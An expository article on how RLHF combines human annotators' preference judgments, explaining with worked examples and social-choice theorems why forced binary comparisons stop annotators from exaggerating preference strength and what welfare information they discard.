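# Binary comparisons as a defense against exaggerated preference strength, and what they discard

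## What annotators are asked and how their answers are combined

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on annotators' judgments of the models' responses. An annotator usually sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is called a binary comparison, or forced choice, because the only allowed answers are "A is better" and "B is better". The annotator cannot say, and so cannot exaggerate, how much better the chosen response is. For the same reason, a strong preference held by a few annotators counts no more per person than a mild preference held by many.

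Human judgments matter most where no program can check whether an answer is right, as with advice, summaries or style. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the dominant kinds of feedback for such tasks are rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring a response) and preferences between responses. Developers also mix the two, for example by using rubrics to generate artificial preference data.

### From a judgment to a trained model

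A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The response from Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, is just the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4's response names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source, since political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response. For training, a developer needs only the prompt, the two responses and a label showing which one was preferred.

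*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used many such labels to train a model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers the contractors had written. Then, to collect comparisons faster, it had each contractor rank between four and nine responses to a prompt and split every ranking into pairs, which gave 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

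The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward. For each pair, training compares the rewards of the two responses and computes a penalty. The penalty is large if the losing response has the higher reward, and it shrinks toward zero as the winning response's reward rises further above the loser's. Training adjusts the network to make the total penalty small. The network can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

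In the last step, the reward model replaces the annotators. The language model, now called the policy, generates responses to new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses with high rewards more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. A common variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that both methods lead to the same policy under the paper's assumptions.

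This procedure treats a pair the same way whether the annotator found the losing response slightly clumsy or dangerous. It also has to combine conflicting answers. The contractors who supplied the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a network that gives each response one reward cannot match both answers when two annotators disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared truth. That works tolerably when someone has misread a response. When annotators want different things, fitting the reward model combines their preferences much as a voting rule does, so the developer has chosen a rule even if nobody thought of it as one.

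The choice of rule can matter even when rewards differ only slightly. Halpern and colleagues note that a small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability from one response to another if the developer lets the policy move far from its starting point.

### Forms of judgment

Developers can ask annotators for more than a choice between two responses. A rating is a number given to a single response, such as 4 out of 5. In a graded comparison, the annotator sees two responses and says which is better and roughly by how much, with answers such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares its title with the statistical survey, describes a five-point version with a tie in the middle and an eight-point version, from Anthropic's early work, with no tie option, so the annotator has to favor one response.

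Much of this extra detail never reaches the reward model. Anthropic's researchers collected eight grades and then reduced them to a binary signal for training. In his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairs with one chosen and one rejected response and keeps ratings separately. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rate the overall quality of responses from 1 to 7, but trained the reward model on comparisons alone. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) finds that human preference datasets seldom let annotators say they are indifferent, since that answer seems uninformative about the pair. An annotator with almost no preference must then still choose a response, and the resulting label looks the same as one from an annotator with a strong preference.

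Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, attribute this restraint to worries about noise, calibration and the mental effort of putting a number on a preference. Fear of exaggeration is not the usual reason. The worries they list concern annotators who try to report their preferences and do it badly, whereas exaggeration is a problem even with annotators who know exactly how strongly they feel.

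### Utility, preference strength and average welfare

Describing what a forced choice leaves out requires a measure of how good a response is for a particular person. Economists call this measure utility. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) apply the idea to generated text, where utility is how good an annotator perceives a text to be. If an annotator's utilities for responses A and B are u(A) and u(B), the difference between them is the strength, or intensity, of that annotator's preference.

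Ordinal feedback gives only the order of the responses, while cardinal feedback also measures how much better one is than another. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of a model that fixes a serious medical error on one prompt and a rival with better spelling and style on two others. Ordinal feedback favors the rival by two wins to one, although the medical fix is worth far more. Their example involves a single developer weighing one prompt against another, but the same thing can happen on a single prompt when the wins come from different people.

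The points on a scale from 1 to 5 have a meaningful order, but they are not necessarily cardinal, because an annotator may see a much bigger step between 1 and 2 than between 4 and 5. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a review of 38 papers that used such scales to evaluate generated text. Researchers treated the distances between points as meaningful in 31 of the papers, and justified doing so in only one. Graded comparisons have the same weakness, because the labels don't specify how much stronger a preference "significantly better" indicates than "slightly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) somewhat confusingly calls graded comparisons "ordinal feedback" because the grades have an order, although they also carry some information about strength.

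A response's average welfare is its mean utility across annotators, which is one way to measure how good the response is for them as a group. Gölz and colleagues call high average welfare a minimal requirement for a model that serves people who disagree. Other standards are possible. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about how utility is spread would choose the first. Average welfare is still the natural measure of what forced choices discard, because it counts every difference in utility at its full size.

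Any such average assumes that annotators' utilities share a scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the utilities must have a common unit for their sum to be meaningful, but they don't need a common zero. Adding a constant to one person's utilities raises the total for every response equally, so the same response still has the highest total. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten, while leaving everyone else's unchanged, can change which response that is.

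Annotators' answers do not prove that they measure utility in the same unit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that even on the same scale from 0 to 100, one annotator may stay between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. They cite a proof that averaging is sound if all annotators agree on the best and worst outcomes and assign the same utilities to those two outcomes. Reference translations might meet this condition in machine translation, but open-ended conversation has no such fixed points. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether people's utilities are comparable even in principle depends on what one takes welfare to be. Comparing utilities between people is harder to defend if welfare is a private experience than if it is an objective good.

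### The Bradley–Terry model

Annotators do not always choose the response with the higher utility, particularly when two responses are close. Most work on reward models describes this inconsistency with a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that an annotator chooses A over B as

P(A over B) = σ(β(u(A) − u(B))),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at t = 0. The factor β, the sensitivity, sets how consistently the annotator chooses the response with higher utility. With β near zero the choices are close to coin flips, and with a very large β they almost never go against the annotator's utilities. For example, if β is 5 and A is better by 0.1, the annotator chooses A about 62% of the time.

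*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) treats β as a measure of the annotator's ability. Gölz and colleagues call it a temperature, and Halpern and colleagues call it an inverse temperature. Since the probability depends on the size of the difference, how often an annotator chooses one option over another can in principle indicate the strength of the preference in a way that a single choice does not.

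RLHF uses the formula both to describe one annotator, with that person's own utilities, and to model all the annotators together. In the second use, developers fit it to everybody's answers at once, with a single reward for each response in place of the many utilities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes the step between the two explicit by averaging the annotators' individual probabilities of choosing A over B and fitting the reward model to that average. Gölz and colleagues say the resulting rewards belong to a "mythical user" whose utilities would best explain the pooled comparisons. That user may not resemble any real annotator, and the rewards may not follow average welfare.

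### Ten annotators and two responses

The two can differ widely, as in this invented example. Ten annotators compare responses A and B to one prompt. Six find A slightly better, perhaps because it reads more smoothly. The other four find A useless, perhaps because it uses terms they do not know, and find B very useful. Their utilities, on a common scale from 0 to 1, are as follows.

| | Utility of A | Utility of B | Preference strength |
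|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 in favor of A |
| Each of the four | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 in favor of B |
| Total for all ten | 0.6 | 3.6 | |
| Average welfare | 0.06 | 0.36 | |

Response B has six times the average welfare of response A. But if every annotator picks the response that gives them higher utility, a forced choice produces six answers for A and four for B. A reward model fitted to those answers gives A the higher reward, and training then pushes the policy toward A.

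Whether this is a loss depends entirely on the common scale. Suppose the six had been using a unit ten times too large, so that their true utility for A is 1 rather than 0.1. The total for A is then 6, against 3.6 for B, and the majority's choice also gives the higher average welfare. Rescaling each annotator's utilities to run from 0 for the worse response to 1 for the better doesn't solve the problem, because with only two responses the totals are 6 and 4, the same as the vote counts.

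If the table's scale is right, the designer would do better to know the strengths, because ten truthful reports of 0.1 and 0.9 would be enough to select B. But the annotators may care which response wins, and each of the six who prefer A could help it by claiming a strength greater than 0.1. The designer must therefore decide whether to ask annotators only for the direction of their preference or also for its strength.

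## Why a forced choice between two responses leaves no room to exaggerate

Suppose the designer asks each of the ten annotators to report the strength of their preference as a number from −1 (the strongest possible preference for B) to 1 (the strongest possible preference for A), with 0 meaning indifference. The designer adds the numbers and selects A if the total is above zero and B if it is below. If everyone reports honestly, each of the six A supporters reports 0.1 and each of the four B supporters reports −0.9. The table shows the total for each side.

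| Reports | Total for A | Total for B | Selected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.6 | 3.6 | B |
| The six A supporters report the extreme, the four B supporters are honest | 6 | 3.6 | A |
| Everyone reports the extreme | 6 | 4 | A |

B wins if everyone reports honestly, but A wins if its six supporters claim the strongest possible preference. The four B supporters can respond only by raising their reports from 0.9 to 1, which adds 0.4 to their total, and B still loses. The final totals, 6 and 4, are just the number of people on each side.

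### Why the extreme report is never worse

Suppose an annotator who prefers A reports r, and everyone else's reports sum to S. A wins if the total, S + r, is positive and loses if it is negative, and a coin toss decides if it is zero. Raising r can improve A's result but never worsen it. The maximum report, r = 1, therefore gives A at least as good a chance as any other report, whatever S is. The same argument with the signs reversed applies to an annotator who prefers B.

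The extreme report is sometimes strictly better than the honest one, and annotators with the weakest preferences have the most room to exaggerate. If an annotator's honest report is 0.1, reporting 1 instead improves A's chances whenever S lies between −1 and −0.1, but if the honest report is 0.9, it helps only when S lies between −1 and −0.9.

In the example, no single A supporter could change the result, because the other nine honest reports add up to −3.1. Four of the six would have to report 1, giving A 4.2 points against 3.6. They could do this without coordinating or knowing anything about the others. An annotator loses nothing by sending an extreme report that doesn't change the result, so each of them can send one in case it does.

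Laslier (2015), in *Heuristic voting under the Alternative Vote*, describes strategic voting under most rules as overstatement, in which a voter who wants B to replace A supports B and opposes A as strongly as the ballot allows. *Preference Intensity Representation* shows that, in large elections, two rules that add up points are strategically equivalent if they offer the same extreme ballots. Adding grades between the extremes therefore does not change which outcomes strategic voters can produce. This result can fail in small electorates, but the paper's counterexample has three candidates. With only two responses, the argument above holds for any number of annotators.

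Once everyone exaggerates, ratings on the scale from −1 to 1 carry no more information than answers to the question "A or B?". The designer learns only how many people chose each response, even though they had to make a more difficult judgment.

The result can be even worse if only some people exaggerate. If all ten annotators instead had a preference of strength 0.5, six for A and four for B, A should win both on average welfare, by 3 to 2, and on votes, by 6 to 4. But if the six are honest and the four report the maximum strength of 1, B wins by 4 to 3. A graded scale gives extra influence to annotators who are willing to exaggerate.

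### The only lie left

Now suppose the designer uses a forced choice, selects the response with more votes and tosses a coin if there is a tie. An annotator who prefers A can misreport that preference only by voting for B, which never helps A. If the other nine annotators split 5 to 4 in favor of A, the false vote turns a win for A into a tie. If they split 5 to 4 in favor of B, it turns a tie into a loss. With any other split, it changes nothing.

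Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, which Börgers and Li define in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018) as one that is optimal regardless of what the others do. A procedure that gives every participant such a strategy is strategyproof. Börgers and Li point out that participants then need not think about the others' motives, or even about whether the others are rational. An annotator facing a forced choice only has to know which response is better.

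*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adapts the definition to training on many noisy labels. In this setting, an annotator lies by labeling pairs as someone with different preferences would. Training is strategyproof if no annotator can expect lying to produce a policy they prefer, whatever data the others supply. The paper also defines a looser version, in which an annotator can gain at most a small amount ε by lying.

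### Why protection requires ignoring strength

Offering fewer grades keeps some information about strength but can still reward exaggeration. If "slightly better" counts for one point and "significantly better" for two, honest answers give A 6 points and B 8, so B wins. But if the six A supporters all choose "significantly better", A wins by 12 to 8.

The designer could also replace the sum with the median, the middle report. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) recommends looking at the median for ratings of a single response. In its example, an evaluator who thinks a response deserves a 3 can pull the average down from 5 to 4 by reporting a lower number. With the median, such a misreport never brings the result closer to the evaluator's true rating. In the ten-annotator example, the median report is 0.1, so the designer would select A.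 With an odd number of annotators, the median is always on the side of the majority. When choosing between two responses, it protects against exaggeration only because it works as a majority vote.

Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, prove that every such compromise must fail. In their model, n people choose between A and B. Each person's utility for A is set at zero, so the sign of their utility for B, u, gives the direction of their preference and its size gives the strength. Nobody is exactly indifferent. A rule takes everyone's reported u and returns the probability of choosing B, so it can involve chance. The rule must be anonymous, meaning that the probability stays the same if two people swap reports.

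Their Lemma 1 states that honesty is a dominant strategy under an anonymous rule if and only if two conditions hold:

- The probability of choosing B depends only on how many people prefer B, and not on how strongly anyone prefers either option.
- This probability never falls as the number of people who prefer B rises.

The proof that honesty requires both conditions has four steps.

1. Change one person's strength but not the direction. Suppose someone who prefers B could report either 0.2 or 0.9, while all other reports stay fixed. If 0.9 gave B a higher probability, a person whose true number was 0.2 would report 0.9. If 0.2 gave B a higher probability, a person whose true number was 0.9 would report 0.2. Honesty is optimal for both only if the two probabilities are equal. The same reasoning applies to someone who prefers A.
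2. Now take two sets of reports in which everyone has the same direction but any number of people differ in strength. Convert one set into the other by changing one person at a time. By the first step, the probability stays the same after each change, so it is the same for both sets.
3. Because the rule is anonymous, it does not matter which people prefer B. Only their number can affect the probability.
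4. Finally, consider a person who prefers A when k − 1 others prefer B. By claiming to prefer B, this person raises the apparent number of B supporters to k. If that lowered the probability of B, the lie would pay. The probability with k supporters must therefore be at least as high as with k − 1.

Conversely, if both conditions hold, misstating the strength of a preference has no effect, and misstating its direction can only make the preferred option less likely. So reporting honestly is optimal whatever the others report.

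The first step is the most important because it explains why no formula can get around the problem. A report of strength is useful to the designer only if it can change the result. If it can, an annotator gains by misstating it for some set of reports from the others. Full protection against misstatement therefore requires ignoring strength.

The lemma still allows the designer to choose among several rules. Majority rule meets both conditions, and so does a rule that selects B only with the support of, say, two thirds of the annotators. Another permitted rule is to draw one annotator at random and follow that person's choice, which in the example would select B with 40% probability. This gives the minority some influence, but they would have the same influence if their preferences were mild. Schmitz and Tröger also work out when majority rule is the best of the permitted rules. Their lemma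 does not cover procedures that charge or pay annotators for their reports, since people in the model care only about which option wins.

In a better-known result from 1952, as Schmitz and Tröger summarize it, Kenneth May showed that majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and is positively responsive. Positive responsiveness means roughly that a tie breaks in favor of an option when one voter moves toward it. May's model includes only the order of each person's preferences, not their strength. Schmitz and Tröger let voters report strength, but show that the rule must ignore it if voters are to report honestly.

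### What the protection assumes

The argument assumes that annotators care only about which response wins. A contractor with no interest in the outcome has no reason to exaggerate, but also no reason to answer carefully. An annotator who earns a bonus for agreeing with colleagues may vote for the response those colleagues are likely to choose, even in a forced choice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference, particularly on complex questions involving values. Strategyproofness is of little use in those cases, because it only removes a reason to misreport a preference and the annotator has none to report.

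The argument also assumes that there are only two responses. With three or more, an annotator may gain by voting against a true favorite in one of the pairs. It further assumes that the designer uses the answers once, to decide between these two responses. In RLHF, the answers also affect the rewards of other responses, so an annotator could answer falsely about one pair to influence those rewards. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that workers have more room to misreport when the model is continuously updated, because they can aim for long-term influence over the platform.

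To manipulate the result, an annotator must also have some idea of how the answers affect it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* suggests that people may have less incentive to manipulate if they don't know the others' preferences or the voting rule. When scores are summed, only ignorance of the rule reduces the incentive much, because an annotator who knows that the designer adds up the scores does best by giving an extreme one, whatever the others do.

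### Whether annotators really exaggerate

There is little direct evidence that annotators exaggerate on graded scales to steer a model. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents once they understand how their answers are combined, but it supports this with a theoretical result that they can have an incentive to misreport, which does not show that they do misreport. The experimental evidence comes mostly from other settings.

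The clearest demonstration is a laboratory experiment by Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*. Groups of five, mostly students, divided 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant received an ideal division and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. In half the sessions, the result was the average of the five proposals, so a participant who wanted more money for a project could pull the average up by asking for too much. Excluding one role in which honesty was the expected strategy, only 5.70% of proposals were honest. When participants did not know one another's ideals, the honest share fell from 21.05% in the first round to 2.34% in the fifth. Many proposed giving the entire budget to a single project.

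People can evidently learn to exaggerate when a procedure averages their answers. But these participants had money at stake, belonged to a group of five and saw the result after every round. A contractor who grades responses for a large dataset has much less influence and normally doesn't see how any particular grade affected the model.

The other half of the sessions used a rule based on the median, under which honesty was part of the expected strategy in 18 of the 20 roles, but only 18.96% of the proposals were honest. Many of the false proposals were harmless, because the participants who made them could not have improved the result by being honest. Still, designers can't assume that people will be honest just because a strategyproof rule removes the reward for lying.

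Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, found that manipulation was surprisingly rare in laboratory elections where voters ranked the options and each rank earned points. This held even among voters who knew the others' preferences, and manipulation rose significantly only when they also knew the others' actual votes. The result is only weak evidence that people won't exaggerate on graded scales. Which false ranking helps a voter depends on how others vote, but on a summed scale the same simple exaggeration is safe however they vote.

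The nearest evidence on feedback to a working algorithm comes from music recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a custom music player and told them different things about how it learned their tastes. Those told that it learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that it learned mainly from listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behavior on the platforms they normally used to influence recommendations. Some of them understated their preferences, ignoring content they liked so that the platform would not show them too much of it.

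These users were shaping their own recommendations, so they had a much more direct reason to act strategically than a hired annotator does. They also gave feedback through buttons and listening time, not on a scale of preference strength. Still, the study suggests that developers should worry more about exaggeration when they collect feedback from a product's users than when they pay contractors to judge responses the contractors will never need.

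Hired annotators do not seem to exaggerate wholesale. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examines NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, in which several annotators graded each pair. The researchers withheld one annotator's judgment and looked at pairs on which all the remaining annotators, at least two of them, favored the same response. The stronger their stated preferences, the more likely the withheld annotator was to favor that response too. If everyone had chosen the strongest grade regardless of the responses, preference strength could not have predicted the withheld judgment. Annotators may still exaggerate more mildly, since the test does not show that the steps between grades are equal or that the grades are accurate.

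The instructions for such datasets may also help keep annotators honest. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reserves "slightly better" for differences that are minor or a matter of personal preference. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) allows "much better" if, for example, one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. A supervisor can check grades against these descriptions, and an annotator who calls a slightly smoother answer "much better" has clearly broken the rules. But the descriptions make this check possible by tying grades to visible features of the responses, so two annotators who follow them will give the same grade even when a factual error ruins the answer for one and hardly matters to the other.

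## Whether the protection lasts when many comparisons are combined

A majority vote between two responses gives an annotator no reason to lie, but training a reward model fits a single set of rewards to many comparisons at once. An answer comparing responses A and C then changes the reward of A, which affects whether A or B gets the higher reward. An annotator who wants B to rank above A can therefore help B by giving a false answer about a pair that doesn't include it.

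### How a pooled fit orders the responses

Suppose annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often, and let P(y over z) be the share of comparisons between y and z that y wins. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y over z) across all other responses z, which equals the share of all its comparisons that y wins. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who promoted a voting rule based on the same idea in the 18th century.

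The Bradley–Terry model turns out to order responses by this score. More exactly, if the developer has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any reward, one response gets a higher reward than another exactly when its Borda score is higher. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. The fit chooses rewards r that minimize the penalty

L(r) = −Σ P(y over z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum covers all ordered pairs of different responses. The sensitivity β does not appear because the fit absorbs it into the size of the rewards. The slope of the penalty with respect to the reward of y is

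Σ [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y over z)],

summed over all other responses z. The rest of the proof has three steps.

1. At the minimum, the slope is zero for every response. The wins that the model predicts for y, summed over its rivals, therefore equal the wins that y really has.
2. Add one half to both totals, as if y had also tied with itself. Since σ(0) is one half, the predicted total becomes F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z, including y.
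3. F is the same function for every response, and it rises with t because σ does. A response with a higher reward must therefore have more wins, and one with more wins must have a higher reward.

The proof does not assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators correctly. According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo and later Bradley and Terry already knew that predicted and actual wins match when the model is assumed to be true. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, stated the theorem for RLHF with annotators who disagree, and warned that these annotators have an incentive to misreport. If a response wins all its comparisons, its reward grows without limit, so they added a small penalty on large rewards, which leaves the order unchanged.

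Real training only approximates this result, because a developer has labels for a small fraction of the possible pairs and a neural network cannot set each response's reward independently of those of similar responses. But the theorem still shows what training approximates, and therefore which false answers would help an annotator.

### Eight annotators and three responses

Suppose eight annotators compare every pair among three responses. Four of them rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst, three rank them B, A, C, and one ranks them C, A, B. The table shows what happens if everyone is honest and what happens if the three B supporters falsely say that C is better than A.

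| | A against B | A against C | B against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 5–3 | 7–1 | 7–1 | A 12, B 10, C 2 |
| The three B supporters say C beats A | 5–3 | 4–4 | 7–1 | A 9, B 10, C 5 |

The false answers make B the winner, and they change the fitted rewards in the same way. With the reward of C set at 0, honest answers give A about 2.17 and B about 1.75, while the false answers give A 0.70 and B 0.88. Training to maximize reward then favors B, although B still loses to A by 5 to 3 when annotators compare the two directly.

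Although every answer is binary, each response's wins still add up to a score. An annotator who prefers B to A and A to C, and answers honestly, gives B two wins, A one and C none, which puts B one win ahead of A. If the same annotator falsely reports preferring C to A, B is two wins ahead of A. Annotators can therefore exaggerate their preference for B over A by misreporting which of A and C they prefer, even though they can't report how strong any preference is.

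If one B supporter lies, A still leads by 11 to 10. If two lie, A and B tie, and if three lie, B wins. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy, because whether it is best for one B supporter depends on what the others do.

This kind of lie is riskier than exaggerating on a summed scale. If the four A supporters respond by falsely saying that C beats B, the totals become A 9, B 6 and C 9, so C ties for first even though seven of the eight annotators consider it the worst response.

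A successful liar also needs to know that A is the main rival and that C is too weak to win. This may be why Kube and Puppe saw so little manipulation until voters knew how the others had voted. A contractor who sees a few pairs from a large dataset rarely knows this much. Users who organize to make a model favor their position may find it much easier to guess which answers compete with theirs.

### What Gibbard's theorem allows

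Changing the rule that combines the comparisons cannot fully solve the problem. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) covers every procedure in which voters rank the options without ties and the rankings determine each option's probability of winning. A voter manipulates such a procedure by submitting a false ranking that gives them a higher expected utility than their true ranking would.

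Gibbard proved that if nobody can ever manipulate a procedure, it must be a random mixture of unilateral and duple rules. Under a unilateral rule, only one person's ballot has any effect. A duple rule can choose only between two options fixed in advance. Chance decides which rule applies, and the ballots don't affect that draw.

The choice of procedures narrows further if they must never select an option that everyone ranks below some other option. With three or more options, the only procedures left draw one voter at random, with probabilities fixed beforehand, and adopt that person's favorite. If each of the eight annotators has an equal chance, this selects A with probability 1/2, B with probability 3/8 and C with probability 1/8.

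A majority vote between two responses is a duple rule, which is why it is safe. Gibbard describes a way to use majority votes with more than two options. The organizer collects the voters' rankings, draws two options at random and picks the one that the majority ranks higher. A false ranking can't influence which pair is drawn. It matters only if it reverses the voter's true preference between those two options, and then it can only help the one the voter likes less.

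Among the eight annotators, A wins two of the three pairs and B wins one, so A's probability is two thirds and B's is one third. If the B supporters lie about A and C, that pair becomes a tie. A drops to one half, C gets one sixth and B stays at one third. This makes the outcome worse for the B supporters, because they prefer A to C.

This procedure gives up the ability to search for the best response. A response that beats all the others wins only if it is drawn, which happens two times out of three with three responses but only 2% of the time with 100. The draw may also consist of two responses that everyone considers poor. Gibbard counts the random-pair vote among his "unattractive" examples, and it suits language models badly because training is meant to find good responses among an enormous number of possible ones.

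### Strategic answers in a full training pipeline

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies this reasoning to training a policy. In its model, each of k annotators labels n pairs chosen in advance. An annotator's utility for a response is a weighted sum of d known features, with weights that differ from person to person. Answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each annotator wants a policy that scores well on their own weights, while the designer wants the highest average welfare.

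The paper shows that annotators can manipulate two existing methods that estimate each person's preferences separately. One of these methods chooses the policy with the highest estimated average welfare. The paper's counterexample uses two features, which we can call brevity and warmth. Response X has 0.5 of each, while response Y has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth. One annotator cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. If both answer honestly, X wins with a total of 1 to Y's 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, X's total falls to 0.5 and Y wins. This raises that annotator's utility from 0.5 to 0.75.

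The same lie would work even if every prompt had only two responses, so that limit wouldn't restore the protection of an isolated vote. The weights that the designer estimates from one prompt also affect the responses to all the others, so someone can still gain on other prompts by answering falsely about one pair.

One dishonest annotator can also do great damage for almost no personal gain. In the paper's worst case, a response is slightly useful to one annotator, useless to the rest, and contains a lot of a feature that nobody values. By claiming to value this feature highly, that annotator can get the response selected and bring average welfare close to zero.

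### The price of preventing manipulation

The paper proves that no strategyproof method, meaning one that gives complete protection, can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare, where k is the number of annotators. This limit holds however many comparisons the method collects. With ten annotators, the guarantee is at most one tenth of the best achievable average welfare.

The proof uses Gibbard's theorem. Suppose each of k annotators has a different favorite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, while one compromise response is worth slightly less than 1 to everybody. The compromise has an average welfare close to 1, while a rule that adopts one person's favorite gets only about 1/k. A rule that chooses between two fixed responses does no better if there are many possible compromises and the relevant one is not in the pair. Real annotators may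 agree much more than this, so the bound is not an estimate of the usual loss.

The paper therefore settles for approximate protection. Its algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, takes its name from maximum likelihood estimates, the weights that best explain an annotator's answers. It works as follows:

1. Fit separate weights to each annotator's answers, along with a range of other weights that those answers leave plausible.
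2. For every feature, take the median of the annotators' weights.
3. Calculate the lowest value each policy could have, given the plausible weights, and choose the policy for which this value is highest.

Unlike Gibbard's theorem, the method also assumes that the designer can choose the average amount of each feature independently of the others. The best policy then has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, so a majority vote between more and less decides each feature. Overstating a weight has no effect, for the same reason that exaggeration is impossible in a single forced choice.

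This assumption is hard to meet. A designer cannot always make answers shorter without also making them less complete, and when features depend on each other, the votes on them are no longer separate.

Even when the assumption holds, the designer has to estimate the weights from noisy answers, and an error can change the sign of a median. An annotator can therefore gain by lying, but the paper shows that the gain is at most roughly √(d/n) times a factor for how well the annotator's pairs cover the possible policies, ignoring constants and logarithms. This guarantee requires data relevant to every policy, not just the best one as ordinary guarantees do, because a lie could push training toward any of them.

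The loss in policy quality has two parts. With the same omissions, average welfare falls short of the best achievable by at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), with the second term again multiplied by a factor for coverage. The second term comes from estimation error, and to keep it constant when the number of annotators doubles, the designer needs four times as many labels from each. The factor k remains in the bound even if all the annotators want the same thing.

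The first term is the error from using the median instead of the mean. Adding annotators eliminates this error only if the median weight approaches the mean weight, which may not happen when preferences are lopsided. Among the ten annotators in the earlier example, the median preference is 0.1 in favor of A, but the mean is 0.3 in favor of B. Recruiting a thousand people with preferences in the same proportions would leave that difference unchanged.

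### When pooled training stays honest

Ordinary pooled training can be strategyproof if the developer uses the rewards differently. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that is given two responses, A and B, and chooses A with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), rather than searching for the response with the highest reward. With this model, no annotator can gain by lying if the pairs in use have the same distribution as the pairs in training, utilities are weighted sums of features, and annotators answer without noise.

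This follows from the Borda proof, where predicted wins match actual wins. Suppose the model will choose between randomly drawn pairs of A, B and C. How often it chooses each response then depends only on that response's total wins. If a B supporter falsely says that C beats A, one win moves from A to C, so the model will choose A less often, C more often and B as often as before. The same lie made B the winner among the eight annotators, but here it only gives B's supporters more of C, their last choice, and less of A, their second.

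Both cases use the same labels and the same fitted rewards. Lying benefits an annotator when the developer picks the response with the highest reward, because a small change in the totals can then change the whole outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that Gibbard's theorem does not restrict them to its mixtures because it allows annotators to have any preferences over outcomes, while their model adds up an annotator's utility over separate pairs. A false answer about one pair therefore brings no advantage on another. For the same reason, deciding every pair by its own majority vote would also be strategyproof.

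These conditions are very different from how developers usually train a chatbot. Chatbots write new responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-reward responses more probable than the votes alone would justify. The absence of noise also matters, because an annotator who sometimes picks the worse response by mistake could gain by answering more consistently than they naturally would, and a developer might misread that consistency as a stronger preference.

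### Reducing each pair to its majority label

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a Bradley–Terry fit to these majority labels ranks responses by how many other responses they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. The proof is the same as for the Borda score, except that each share P(y over z) is now either 1 or 0.

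When all eight annotators answer honestly, A beats B and C, and B beats C. When the three B supporters lie, A and C tie. If a tie counts as half a win, A has 1.5 wins, B has 1 and C has 0.5, so A still comes first. A false answer changes the majority labels only if it changes who wins a pair or creates a tie, so small groups have fewer chances to manipulate the result.

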